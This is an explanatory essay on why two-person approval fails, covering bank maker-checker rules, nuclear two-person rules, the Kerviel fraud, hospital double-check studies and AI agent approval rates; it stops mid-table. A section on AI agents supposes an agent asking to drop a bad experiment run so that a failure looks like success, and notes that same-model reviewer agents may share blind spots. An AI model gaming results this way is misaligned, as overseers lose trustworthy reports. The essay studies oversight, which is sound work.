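# Why dual sign-off fails: rubber-stamping, collusion and reviewers who share blind spots

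## What dual sign-off is and what it assumes

Suppose a clerk at a small company enters a $40,000 payment to a supplier in the company's online banking system. The clerk can prepare the payment but not release it. A colleague opens the request on another device, compares the account number and amount with the invoice, and either releases the payment or rejects it.

Dual sign-off is a rule that an action needs a second party's approval before it takes effect. The requester, here the clerk, prepares the decision and asks for approval. The approver must agree before the decision takes effect. Banks, armed forces and computer administrators use some version of the rule, under names that overlap but don't mean quite the same thing.

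### Variants of the rule

Banks call dual sign-off "maker-checker". *Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024), a guide for Citi's business customers, describes a "maker" who creates a transaction and a "checker" who approves it. The customer decides which payments need a checker, by type or by value, and names a pool of people who may act as one. Kayhan recommends at least three, so that the company can still pay its bills when someone is ill or on holiday.

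In banking more broadly, the same idea is called the four-eyes principle. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference work on risk management, defines it in its entry *Four Eyes Principle* as a requirement that a second individual who is "independent and competent" review any activity that carries material risk. The usual example is a loan, which a second person has to review and sign. Some banks extend the principle to teams, so that one group builds a risk model and another validates it.

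Dual sign-off for nuclear weapons is called the two-person rule. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* chapter, at least two people must be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a weapon. Both must know the task, be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized action, and have passed a screening that covers security clearance, medical fitness and professional qualifications. Each watches the other, so neither is permanently the requester or the approver.

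A second signature protects only against the faults that the second person is supposed to look for. Missile launch crews are an example. According to the Open Risk Manual, two operators compare the code in a launch order with a sealed copy, which they keep in a safe with two locks. Each operator can open only one of the locks. They then turn two launch keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach, and a crew in another control center has to do the same. The operators verify that the order is authentic. They don't judge whether it is wise, because the President alone decides on the use of nuclear weapons, a policy restated in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024).

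In computer security, dual sign-off appears as "dual authorization" in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency. Under this control, a sensitive command runs only after two authorized people approve it. The catalogue also lists a broader control, separation of duties, which divides a process among several people so that no one controls all of it. One of NIST's examples, on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* page, is that the staff who manage access to a system should not also manage its audits. Separation of duties need not involve any approval. If one employee receives cheques and another reconciles the bank statements, neither signs off on the other's work, but a theft by the first would probably show up in the second's figures. Dual sign-off is the special case in which one person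 prepares an action and another approves it.

### Honest mistakes and abuse by one person

The two purposes of dual sign-off are to catch honest mistakes, such as a mistyped account number, and to stop one person from abusing their position, for example by paying company money into a private account. Organizations often adopt it without saying which purpose they have in mind. Kayhan lists both among the benefits, along with protection against outsiders who trick an employee or steal a password. NIST's entry on dual authorization mentions only threats from insiders.

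The two purposes require different kinds of approver. To catch an honest mistake, an approver mainly needs knowledge, attention and a fresh look at the case. Being the requester's close friend does little harm, because the requester also wants the mistake found and will usually share whatever helps to find it.

A requester who is stealing will hide the evidence, so the approver needs a source of information that the requester does not control, such as a phone call to the supplier, and must have no share in the proceeds. Expertise may matter less. A thief with one stolen password cannot complete a payment that needs two logins, even if the second employee knows little about invoices, as long as that employee does not approve unexpected requests. Having to recruit an accomplice is also a deterrent. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* standard is based on the principle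 that malicious collusion between two people is much less likely than misconduct by one.

Measures that serve one purpose can hurt the other. To make collusion harder, NIST suggests rotating the people who give dual authorization, but a newly rotated approver may know less about the work. In a sharper case, the Department of Defense bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access from two-person teams that could have access to a nuclear weapon. Sigma 14 covers information about how someone could deliberately cause an unauthorized detonation. The rule excludes people who would be among the best at carrying out sabotage, but who would presumably also be among the best at recognizing it.

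### The three conditions

For either purpose, the second signature protects only if three things are true of the approver.

Dual sign-off assumes that the approver can detect a bad request. This takes knowledge of the subject, enough time, and access to both the request and the evidence behind it. Without these, approvers usually rubber-stamp, meaning they approve without an examination that could have led to refusal. Some organizations cannot meet this condition at all. The Open Risk Manual notes that the four-eyes principle may be impossible to apply where one person has expertise that nobody else can replicate, and that a check based on documents may be inadequate where the documents do not fully record how people reached the decision.

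Dual sign-off assumes that the approver and the requester make different mistakes. Two competent people who learned the job from the same faulty manual will make the same mistake, so one will approve it in the other's work. The result is a false approval, a wrong request that both people accept. It is hard to notice afterwards because the record shows two careful people in agreement.

Weapon designers build this condition into hardware. A modern US warhead contains two "stronglinks", switches that keep electrical energy away from the parts that set off the detonation. According to the Department of Defense, one opens only on a signal that a human must enter and that the weapon does not store. The other opens when sensors detect the expected flight path. Because the two respond to different signal patterns, a flaw that defeats one should leave the other working. Two copies of the same switch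 would give much less protection, because they could share the flaw. Citi's definition of dual approval requires only two separate individuals, so two clerks with identical training would qualify.

*The approver is willing to refuse.* An approver may see the problem and sign anyway, perhaps because the requester is senior or because a refusal would hold up the whole team. In the worst case, the requester and approver collude to let through what the approver should refuse. Skill and independent judgment don't help if the approver does not use them.

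### The arithmetic, and the word "independently"

The appeal of dual sign-off is easy to see in numbers. Suppose a requester errs on 10% of cases. Suppose also that the approver has a miss rate of 5%, the miss rate being the probability that an approver passes a request that is wrong. If the approver's misses are independent of the requester's errors, the share of all cases that go through wrong is

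0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

If 100 out of 1,000 requests are wrong and the approver stops 95 of them, 5 get through. To reach the same result alone, the requester would have to make one-twentieth as many errors, which is rarely possible. Even an approver who misses 30% of the errors cuts the error rate from 10% to 3%.

The multiplication is correct by definition if the 5% was measured on this requester's actual errors, but usually nobody has measured that. An organization may know how often the approver misses errors in general, and it assumes that the same rate applies here. That assumption is what "independently" means. If the requester tends to go wrong on the same cases that the approver finds difficult, the true miss rate is higher than 5%. An approver who shares every one of the requester's misconceptions leaves the error rate at 10%. Much of the evidence on dual sign-off, from human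 checkers and from AI systems, tests whether the independence assumption holds.

Fraud also breaks the calculation, because a dishonest requester, unlike someone making an honest mistake, can choose the request that the approver is most likely to pass. A miss rate measured on typing mistakes is therefore little help in estimating how often an approver would miss theft.

The calculation also leaves out the time approvers take and the good requests they sometimes refuse. NIST tells organizations to consider the risk of dual authorization where public safety depends on an immediate response, since a command that waits for a second person may come too late.

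### One approver or two

"Dual" can describe two arrangements. In the payment example, one person prepares the request and another checks and approves it. In the launch center, two people check and approve an order that came from somewhere else.

With two approvers, the calculated error rate is even lower. If the requester gets 10% of cases wrong and each approver misses 5% of errors, the share of cases that go through wrong is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00025, or one in 4,000. But the approvers' misses now have to be unrelated to each other as well as to the requester's errors. That is a lot to expect of two people who read the same file, because anything the requester left out of it is missing for both.

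The European Union's AI Act requires dual sign-off for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Under the current Article 14(5), on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organization that uses such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. *Recital 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the explanatory passage that accompanies the article, attributes this requirement to the serious consequences of an incorrect match for the person concerned.

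In the European Commission's examples, the two-person requirement covers a system that compares a face from CCTV with a database of pictures from the internet, without the person's active involvement. It does not cover a camera at a stadium gate that looks for banned fans, because visitors actively step in front of it and the identification therefore does not count as remote. The requirement also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. This exemption is large, because a wrong match in those areas can lead to someone losing their liberty.

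The requirement does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Of the three conditions, the article covers detection fairly well by requiring competence and training, and its requirement of "authority" at least gives the two people the standing to refuse. It is less clear about whether they err on different cases. "Separately" could mean that neither sees the other's verdict, but the article does not make this explicit. Under the recital, the two people may work for the same organization, one of them may be the person operating the system, and automatic log entries may be enough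 to record their verifications. The wording could arguably allow the second person to confirm a match after seeing the first person's confirmation. Both people also start from the match that the machine proposed.

### AI agents in both roles

Under Article 14(5), a machine proposes and people approve. AI agents, language models that use tools and act over many steps with little supervision, can fill both roles. One agent prepares a decision, another reviews it, and a person may see only the outcome. Research suits this arrangement because it involves a steady flow of varied decisions that someone should check.

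An agent may ask to start a costly training run, in which a model learns from data. The run can occupy many chips for weeks. The request would include the settings, the budget and the expected result. A wrong setting, or test questions left in the training data by mistake, may go unnoticed until the money is spent.

Suppose an agent runs an experiment 20 times. Nineteen runs average 71 and one scores 40. The agent attributes the low score to a hardware fault and asks to drop that run, which would raise the overall average from 69.5 to 71. If the method to beat scores 70, dropping the run turns a failure into a success. The approver cannot judge the request from the agent's summary and needs the hardware logs.

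An agent may also ask to have a result accepted as established so that other agents can build on it. A wrong approval does no immediate harm, but it later damages all the work that relied on the result, and by then the damage may be difficult to trace.

Both purposes of dual sign-off carry over to these cases, since an agent can be honestly wrong about the hardware fault or can pursue a good score at the expense of a true result. The idea of a second party carries over less easily. Two clerks are separate people even if they trained together, but two agents may run on the same underlying model and differ only in their instructions, in which case they may well share the same blind spots. An approving agent could start with an advantage over a human manager in detecting problems, because it can read the complete logs of all 20 runs before answering, provided someone has given it the logs and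 told it to read them.

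## Approvers who lack the time or knowledge to check

An AI agent may be able to read the logs of all 20 runs before it answers a request. A human approver has a queue. Suppose 60 requests arrive in a working day of 480 minutes, which leaves 8 minutes for each. A real check, which includes going through the evidence, takes 40 minutes. The approver can then check 12 requests, or 20%, and has to pass the other 48 unread. If a real check catches 80% of errors, the share of all errors that the approver catches is

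0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, or 16%.

The approver misses 84% of wrong requests. If the requester gets 10% of cases wrong, six of the 60 requests sent each day would be wrong, and about five of those would take effect. Dual sign-off would cut the error rate only from 10% to 8.4%, although the file would show 60 signatures.

The problem in this example is a lack of time, not laziness or timidity. Checking all 60 requests properly would take 2,400 minutes a day, so the organization needs five approvers and has one. An approver who insisted on real checks would clear 12 requests a day, leave 48 waiting, and probably look like the least productive person in the office.

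If the approver instead spends eight minutes on every request, detection stays at 16%, provided the chance of finding an error grows in proportion to the time spent. Detection is higher if most errors are easy to spot, like a wrong account number, and much lower if they only show up after half an hour in the logs. Checking only the riskiest requests can help more. If the 12 that the approver picks contain half of the day's errors, detection rises to 0.50 × 0.80 = 40%. But sorting requests also takes time, and a dishonest requester will try to make a bad one look routine.

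### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model that distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. An approver has formal authority by definition, but she has real authority only if she knows enough to use that right.

In the model, a requester and an approver face several possible projects that look identical at the outset. Some are bad enough that neither party would pick one blindly. Each can make an effort to learn what the projects are worth. The approver succeeds with probability E and the requester with probability e, and a higher probability costs more effort. Three things can then happen:

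- With probability E, the approver is informed and chooses the project she likes best, whatever the requester proposed.
- With probability (1 − E)e, only the requester is informed. He proposes his own favorite and she accepts it.
- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), neither knows anything and no project goes ahead.

If E is 20% and e is 90%, the approver really decides in 20% of cases and the requester in 72%, although the approver signs all of them.

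An uninformed approver accepts because she expects to gain by it. Let B be what her own favorite project would bring her, and αB what she can expect from the requester's favorite. The number α measures how far their interests agree, and Aghion and Tirole assume that it is above 0 and at most 1. Refusing brings her nothing and accepting brings αB, so she rubber-stamps, and she is right to. Her expected payoff is

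EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her effort.

Raising E is therefore worth (1 − αe)B per unit. If the requester is well informed and wants nearly the same things as the approver (e = 0.9, α = 0.9), this is 0.19B. If the requester is equally well informed but their interests mostly differ (α = 0.3), it is 0.73B, almost four times as much. An approver with a competent and trustworthy requester therefore has little reason to check.

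An approver can become overloaded when she supervises many requesters. Her burden depends on the total attention she gives them, so every additional requester makes further attention more burdensome, and each gets less. If the burden rises with the square of total attention and the requesters' own efforts stay the same, doubling their number halves E. In the full model E falls further, because requesters who expect less interference put in more effort themselves, which gives the approver even less reason to check.

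Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best with more subordinates than the boss can comfortably supervise, because an overloaded boss cannot stifle initiative. That may suit a company that wants ideas from its divisions, but it applies poorly to dual sign-off, where the approver's job is to stop bad requests. They themselves distinguish their model from cases such as embezzlement, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and closer monitoring improves behavior.

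Urgency also leads to rubber-stamping. In one version of the model, the approver starts investigating only when the proposal arrives, and each day she spends on it is a day of lost profit. Suppose each day of investigation has a 10% chance of settling the question, and the project would be profitable for 30 days. Ignoring interest, she should sign without looking if α/(1 − α) is at least 0.10 × 30 = 3, or α is at least 0.75. For a project that lasts only 10 days, the threshold for α falls to 0.5. One example in the paper is the outside member of a thesis jury, who usually has to accept the thesis if they first see it when it is finished.

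All of this assumes that the approver is right about α. In the basic model, she never expects to lose by accepting an informed requester's proposal, but she would if the requester were a thief. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a milder version of this problem, in which one of the projects would lose the approver money. If the requester can prove what he knows, she can refuse to sign until he has ruled out the losing project, and she need not investigate the projects herself. This is probably the paper's most useful result for an overloaded approver, since it moves the work to the person who already has the information. It fails if she cannot tell real proof from forged proof.

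### Why rare errors are missed more often

Approvers with enough time and knowledge can still miss bad requests when such requests are rare. The best evidence comes from experiments on visual search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a rough imitation of airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

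Part of the explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner and demand more evidence before they report a target. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that volunteers could still tell targets from distractors as well as before, but had raised their threshold for saying "yes". Several attempts to shift the threshold back failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked.

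Fleck and Mitroff (2007) objected that many of these misses were slips of the hand. Volunteers who had pressed "no" hundreds of times in a row pressed it once more and noticed too late. When Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then repeated the test with more realistic baggage images and found many misses even with corrections allowed. So the slips seem to explain the effect in simple displays but not in difficult ones.

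Trained professionals show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. That session differed from daily work in other ways too, such as the readers knowing they were in a study, so the rarity of cancer may not explain the whole gap.

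These numbers come from visual search, so applying them to people who approve payment requests or experiment logs is an extrapolation. Still, approvers seem likely to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If so, a miss rate measured in training, where bad examples are common, will make an approver look better than they are on the job. Fewer errors may still get through in total when they are rare. If half of all cases contain errors and the approver misses 7% of them, 3.5% of cases go through wrong, compared with only 0.3% if 1% of cases contain errors and the approver misses 30% of them.

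### Société Générale

The French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion through a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, whose work several layers of managers and controllers were supposed to check. The most detailed account is *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's internal inspectors. The bank had an interest in how the story was told, and the inspectors could not question everyone because of the criminal investigation. Still, much of the report is unflattering to the bank.

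Kerviel's job was to trade turbo warrants, options that lapse if a price crosses a set level, and to hedge them so that the bank carried little risk. From 2005 he also made unhedged bets on shares and stock indices. He hid them by entering fictitious trades in the opposite direction, which made his overall position look small. He chose types of trade that nobody would need to confirm for days or weeks, cancelled them before confirmation was due, and entered new ones. The inspectors counted 947 fictitious trades of this kind.

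Kerviel's desk manager resigned in January 2007. The desk had no direct supervisor from 12 January to 1 April, and the manager one level up did not arrange a substitute. The most senior trader formally validated most of the desk's monthly earnings but carried out no effective checks. In March, Kerviel himself validated the earnings of his main trading account. His hidden position in index futures, which are contracts to buy or sell an index at a later date, grew from about €850 million on 24 January to about €5.5 billion by the end of March.

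The new desk manager, who started in April, had no specific knowledge of trading. His superior knew this and gave him no written instructions until November. The manager properly carried out one of his two main checks, confirming that the desk's net position stayed within its €125 million risk limit. That check could not reveal the fraud, because the fictitious trades cancelled out the real ones in the net figure. He did not carry out the other check, which was to look regularly at two systems, one explaining each trader's profits and losses and one listing the day's trades. The inspectors concluded that doing so would have exposed the fraud. He told the inspectors that he trusted his traders to answer questions.

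In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the manager's chance of learning what Kerviel was doing (E) was close to zero, and he assumed that Kerviel's interests matched the bank's (a high α). He and his superior were also busy in the second half of 2007 with rapid growth, staff turnover and the subprime mortgage crisis. They gave Kerviel's activity little attention because turbo warrants seemed to carry the lowest operational risk. This is the sorting problem from the example of the 60 requests, because they spent their limited time on the cases that looked risky and Kerviel's did not.

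Inexperience does not excuse missing every warning sign, because some of the numbers would look odd even to a manager who knew nothing about turbo warrants. Kerviel's declared earnings grew sixfold in a year, to €43 million, or 59% of the desk's total. In November 2007 the futures exchange Eurex wrote to the bank with questions about his trading, citing purchases worth nearly €1.2 billion within two hours. The higher manager, who was experienced, learned in July of two €500 million cash loans to Kerviel's main account and only asked whether he needed to renew them.

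#### Controls that staff carried out as written

Besides his managers, several departments in operations, accounting and risk control looked at Kerviel's trades. They did not approve trades in advance, but when a system or an employee flagged an anomaly, someone had to accept an explanation before it was closed, which worked much like an approval.

According to Société Générale, staff rarely broke the procedures. They asked Kerviel what had happened, he gave an answer or cancelled the trade, and the anomaly disappeared. The procedures did not require them to check his answer or tell a superior, even when the amounts were very large. In May 2007, for instance, an employee noticed a trade due to mature on a Saturday. The trade was fictitious, but nobody pursued it. The market risk department attributed its own alerts about him to recurring problems in recording trades, an understandable conclusion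 for people who see many harmless errors and almost no fraud.

PwC (2008), the audit firm that assisted the board's special committee, found that the control staff were too junior and too few for the volume of trading. Much of their work was manual. PwC also concluded that the bank had confused clearing discrepancies with checking whether the explanations for them were true. More staff would not have solved this second problem, because people following the same procedure would have cleared discrepancies faster but still not checked the explanations.

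A check on Kerviel's trades nearly succeeded in January 2008. Between 2 and 18 January, he built up a position of €49 billion. Around the same time, eight older fictitious trades, which he had just moved to a small outside broker, set off an alert about the risk that the broker might not pay. On 8 January an employee asked him about them. She later admitted that she had not understood his explanation. He cancelled the trades the next day, the alert disappeared from the daily report, and by 10 January the departments involved considered the problem solved.

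A different department used data saved on 8 January, before the cancellation, to calculate how much capital the bank had to hold, so the eight trades appeared again on 15 January. The employee in charge didn't understand Kerviel's explanation either, but she took it to her manager. Three days of e-mails and meetings followed. One accountant who pressed for an investigation later described his own message as overzealous, because another team had already verified the paperwork, which was forged. On the evening of 18 January a group of managers decided to phone the bank that Kerviel had by then named as the true counterparty, and the call revealed that the trades did not exist.

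The two employees seem to have understood about equally little, but the second treated her confusion as a reason to keep the question open, and her data came from a file Kerviel could no longer change. The phone call was an external check because its result did not depend on anyone's opinion of his explanation. The bank sold the position over the following three days at a loss of €6.4 billion, which his hidden 2007 profit of €1.5 billion reduced to €4.9 billion.

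#### How many alerts there were

Published counts of the warnings differ. The *Los Angeles Times*, in *Bank ignored warning signs*, gave 75, and the alerts tabulated in the interim findings in Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008) add up to the same number. The final report from May lists 74, because the inspectors had removed one alert from each of two categories and added one to a third. The trade publication Risk.net, in *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, attributed a count of 93 to the bank's report without explaining it, and neither table supports that figure.

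The final figure of 74 alerts is the best one to use, but the inspectors counted any e-mail exchange in which control staff discussed an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. They found a direct link to the fraud in 39 cases, an indirect link in 25 and no established link in 10. No one person saw the full list at the time. The alerts were spread over a year and a half and many teams, and Kerviel varied his methods partly to avoid facing the same people too often.

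#### The trading assistant and the courts

The interim report found no sign that anyone had helped Kerviel, but the final report described "indications of internal collusion" involving his trading assistant, who belonged to the operations division and was supposed to provide a first level of control over him. The assistant had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. On 31 December 2007 he had also sent Kerviel an e-mail with a figure of about €1.464 billion in the subject line, close to the hidden profit the inspectors later calculated. The inspectors had not been able to question him, and wrote that the courts would have to confirm the suspicion.

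The courts did not confirm that Kerviel's assistant knowingly helped him. The Irish Examiner's *Kerviel assistant handed preliminary charges* reported that the assistant faced preliminary charges on suspicion of knowingly helping to enter false data. But the bank's lawyer said in August 2009 that the assistant had been cleared, according to a news story reposted as Transparency International BiH's *Trader faces trial over alleged 7b fraud* (2009). The Tribunal de Grande Instance de Paris' *Jugement* (2010) names Kerviel as the only person prosecuted. If the assistant did not know what he was entering, he belongs with the other controllers who accepted what the trader told them. When colleagues questioned the assistant about a discrepancy in July 2007, he asked Kerviel for an explanation and passed it on unchanged, though his department was supposed to be independent of Kerviel.

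Kerviel told prosecutors that the bank's complacency had made him think it knew what he was doing. In 2010 the criminal court convicted him of breach of trust, forgery and computer hacking, sentenced him to three years in prison with two more suspended, and ordered him to repay the full loss, according to JURIST's *France court sentences ‘rogue trader’ to 3 years in prison for bank fraud* (2010). In 2014 France's highest appeals court upheld the finding that he had acted without the bank's knowledge but overturned the damages, according to JURIST's *France top court jails ‘rogue trader’ Kerviel, overturns fine* (2014). An appeal court in Versailles reduced the damages to €1 million in 2016. It held that the bank's "multiple faults" in supervising him had played a major and decisive role in the size of the loss, as Mediapart's *French court slashes SocGen trader Jérôme Kerviel's damages to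 bank* reported.

### Approvers who are far from the work

Société Générale's control staff worked outside the trading desk, so they were harder to pressure but often could not judge a trader's explanation. Software companies face the same trade-off when they decide who must approve a change to a running system. The approver can be a teammate who reads the code or an outsider, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board that meets regularly to review proposed changes.

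DORA, a research program at Google that surveys software professionals, compared these arrangements in *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*. Respondents whose organizations required outside approval for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group for software delivery performance. Some of this gap is to be expected, because the performance measure includes speed and waiting for a board takes time. But DORA also found no evidence that a more formal approval process was associated with fewer failed changes.

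The evidence comes from a survey, so it cannot establish cause. A company that has just had a serious outage may set up a board in response, which would make boards look worse than they are. Most failed changes are honest mistakes, so the survey provides little evidence about deliberate abuse. An outside approver could still be worth having against abuse, where distance from the team is an advantage. For honest mistakes, the result fits the capacity argument, since a board that reviews dozens of changes in one meeting has a few minutes for each and knows less about the code than the people who wrote it.

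### Approving the actions of AI agents

People who supervise AI agents get many more requests than a change board does. By default, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these prompts. The company is concerned about approval fatigue, where people stop paying attention to what they approve. The approval rate does not show that this is happening, but it is plausible, since a prompt may interrupt a programmer every few minutes and most of the commands are harmless.

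An approval rate mixes together how good the requests are and how good the approver is. If p is the share of requests that are wrong, m the miss rate and f the share of good requests that the approver refuses, then

approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + pm.

Very different approvers can produce the same 93%:

| Approver | Wrong requests (p) | Miss rate (m) | Good requests refused (f) | Approval rate | Wrong requests passed, per 100 requests |
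|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 7% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 0 |
| Overloaded | 20% | 65% | 0% | 93% | 13 |
| Refuses at random | 7% | 93% | 7% | 93% | 6.5 |

The perfect approver and the one who refuses at random face the same requests. To tell them apart, someone has to know which requests were wrong, for example by planting a few errors.

Requesters also adapt to their approvers. Aghion and Tirole point out that anyone who measures real authority by how often a boss overrules subordinates must correct for self-censorship, because people don't propose what they expect to be rejected. A strict approver may therefore have a very high approval rate. Something similar could happen with an AI agent if its developers trained it to avoid actions that users tend to refuse.

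Approval rates also leave out people who have stopped approving individual actions. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them seem to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong, instead of approving every step. This may be a better use of limited attention, provided they notice any damage while it can still be undone.

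## How the first check weakens the second

An approver with enough time and knowledge may still catch fewer errors when someone else is also checking than they would alone. One reason is social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task in a team than alone. An approver who knows that a careful colleague has already gone through the figures may read them faster. Another is priming, where the first person's answer shapes what the second looks for.

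Suppose a doctor orders 0.5 mg of a drug per kilogram for a child who weighs 12 kg, so the correct dose is 6 mg. A nurse misreads the weight as 21 kg, draws up 10.5 mg, and asks a colleague to confirm 10.5 mg for a 21 kg child. The colleague multiplies 0.5 by 21, gets 10.5 and signs. She may have worked hard, and her arithmetic is right, but this is a primed check, because the first nurse told her what to expect. In an independent check, she would take the weight from the chart, work out 6 mg, and only then compare answers.

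In *Check Mate*, a paper on high-hazard industries, Watson and Sides point out that people trust two-person checks despite a lack of evidence. Hospitals are one of the few places where researchers have watched such checks closely.

### Double checks in a children's hospital

*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of how far nurses follow double-checking rules and why. In one of the most detailed, by Westbrook and colleagues (2021), observers shadowed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. Over 22 weeks they recorded 5,140 doses given to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know how each dose had been checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts. An error was any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except giving the drug at the wrong time.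 This broad definition partly explains the high error rates.

Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. It also required the check to be independent, and told nurses not to share details of the drug before or during it. The observers saw something else:

- Nurses made an independent double check for 36 doses (1.0%).
- They made a primed double check for 3,296 doses (92.5%).
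- They made an incomplete double check or none for 231 doses (6.5%).

A check counted as primed if the nurses shared information at any one step. The 92.5% therefore covers checks ranging from a single remark to one nurse agreeing with whatever the other said. The observers' data could not show whether the amount of priming mattered.

Errors were about as common with a double check (72 per 100 doses) as without one (71 per 100). After adjustment for 13 characteristics of patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), where 1 would mean equal odds of an error. The interval includes 1, so the association is not significant, but it also includes a 35% reduction in the odds. Only 231 doses lacked a complete double check, so the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a moderate, worthwhile benefit.

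For the other 1,577 doses, mostly lower-risk ones such as creams and vitamins, nurses could choose whether to double-check. They double-checked 416 and made fewer errors on them, 29 per 100 doses against 37 for the rest (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95). Only seven of these optional checks were independent, so independence cannot explain the better result. Westbrook and colleagues suggest that nurses ask for a second look when they are unsure, which is when it helps most. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. However, nurses who were not multitasking were also more likely to ask, and they probably make fewer errors with or without a colleague. Statistical adjustment may not remove all of that difference.

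Where double-checking was mandatory, nurses' choices about which doses to check could also have hidden a benefit. In a Dutch study that Zhao and colleagues include, nurses said they deliberately skipped double checks when the risk seemed low. If the Sydney nurses did the same, the doses they double-checked were the harder ones, and an error rate equal to that of the unchecked doses would mean that double-checking had helped.

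Each double check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, not counting the time spent finding that nurse. Across the hospital, this came to about 133 nurse-hours a day, or roughly A$2.7 million a year.

The Sydney study cannot show whether independent checks work, because nurses hardly ever made them. Westbrook and colleagues had to combine them with the primed checks in the analysis, so they tested the double check as nurses actually make it. They found no clear sign that requiring it reduced errors.

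A randomized experiment they describe is more encouraging. Douglass and colleagues assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to double-check or single-check in a simulation with planted errors. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs (33%) found errors, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs (9%). Random assignment removes the problem of nurses choosing which doses to check. The groups were small, though, and a standard test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the difference could be due to chance. But four of the single-checking pairs double-checked anyway, which would have narrowed the gap. Two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors, and in some pairs the second nurse wrongly reassured a colleague who had raised a concern, or rushed her.

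### Why nurses rarely check independently

The Sydney hospital had a detailed policy with a flow chart, so vague instructions are a poor explanation, although some nurses may not have read it. Zhao and colleagues mostly blame working conditions. In a survey of 48 nurses at a British children's hospital, 41 named interruptions as a barrier to double-checking and 31 named the lack of an available second nurse. In New Zealand, junior nurses hesitated to ask senior ones for fear of annoying them or seeming to question their expertise.

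Telling a colleague the answer saves her time, so busy nurses have a reason to do it. In another British study in the review, nurses completed 11 of the 15 steps of a double check at least 90% of the time, but independently calculated the dose in only 30% of cases. That calculation is one of the more laborious steps, and the one most likely to expose an error like the misread weight.

Training staff to double-check does not make a second person available. After a Malaysian neonatal unit retrained its nurses and introduced a written procedure, the share of doses with a counterchecked calculation fell from 79% to 5%. The researchers attributed this mainly to the lack of a second nurse and a reluctance to interrupt busy colleagues. A large Chinese hospital, by contrast, reported from inspections and nursing records that staff carried out 100% of required independent double checks on high-risk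 drugs. Records can show that two people signed, but not that they worked separately. More than 90% of the mandated checks in Sydney would also have appeared compliant in the records.

Working conditions probably don't fully explain why double checks miss errors. Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025), in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, watched 86 pairs of nurses, assistants and physicians in a training exercise at Lausanne University Hospital, where the geriatric department requires an independent double check for opioids. Each pair prepared morphine for a mannequin in a separate room, with no other patients to look after. Only 60% of pairs noticed that the wristband did not match the patient's record, and 55% noticed a documented opioid allergy. The median pair performed one of the seven elements of a proper double check, and only 29% went back to the original prescription and drug. The study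 had no comparison group of people who checked alone, so these numbers don't show how much the second person added.

### When the second inspector sees the first one's marks

Loafing is hard to separate from priming on a hospital ward, because an observer cannot easily see how much effort a nurse is making. Cymek (2024) measured effort directly in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. Volunteers searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, hidden in visual noise and sometimes accompanied by a harmless F. Only one image in ten contained an E. The images were blurred except in a small window that moved with the mouse, so Cymek could record how much of each image people uncovered and how long they took.

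In the first experiment, 20 people worked alone, 19 believed they were the first of two inspectors, and 21 believed they were the second. Second inspectors did not see the first inspectors' marks. The partners' computers were not really connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards. Neither group loafed, as inspectors in both positions spent about as long and searched about as much of each image as people working alone.

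The second experiment, with 57 people, was nonblinded, so second inspectors saw marks that seemed to come from their partner. Cymek had scripted these marks, which were on every target in the first three quarters of the images and on none of the nine targets in the last quarter.

| Average result | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: targets found | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
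| Nonblinded: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
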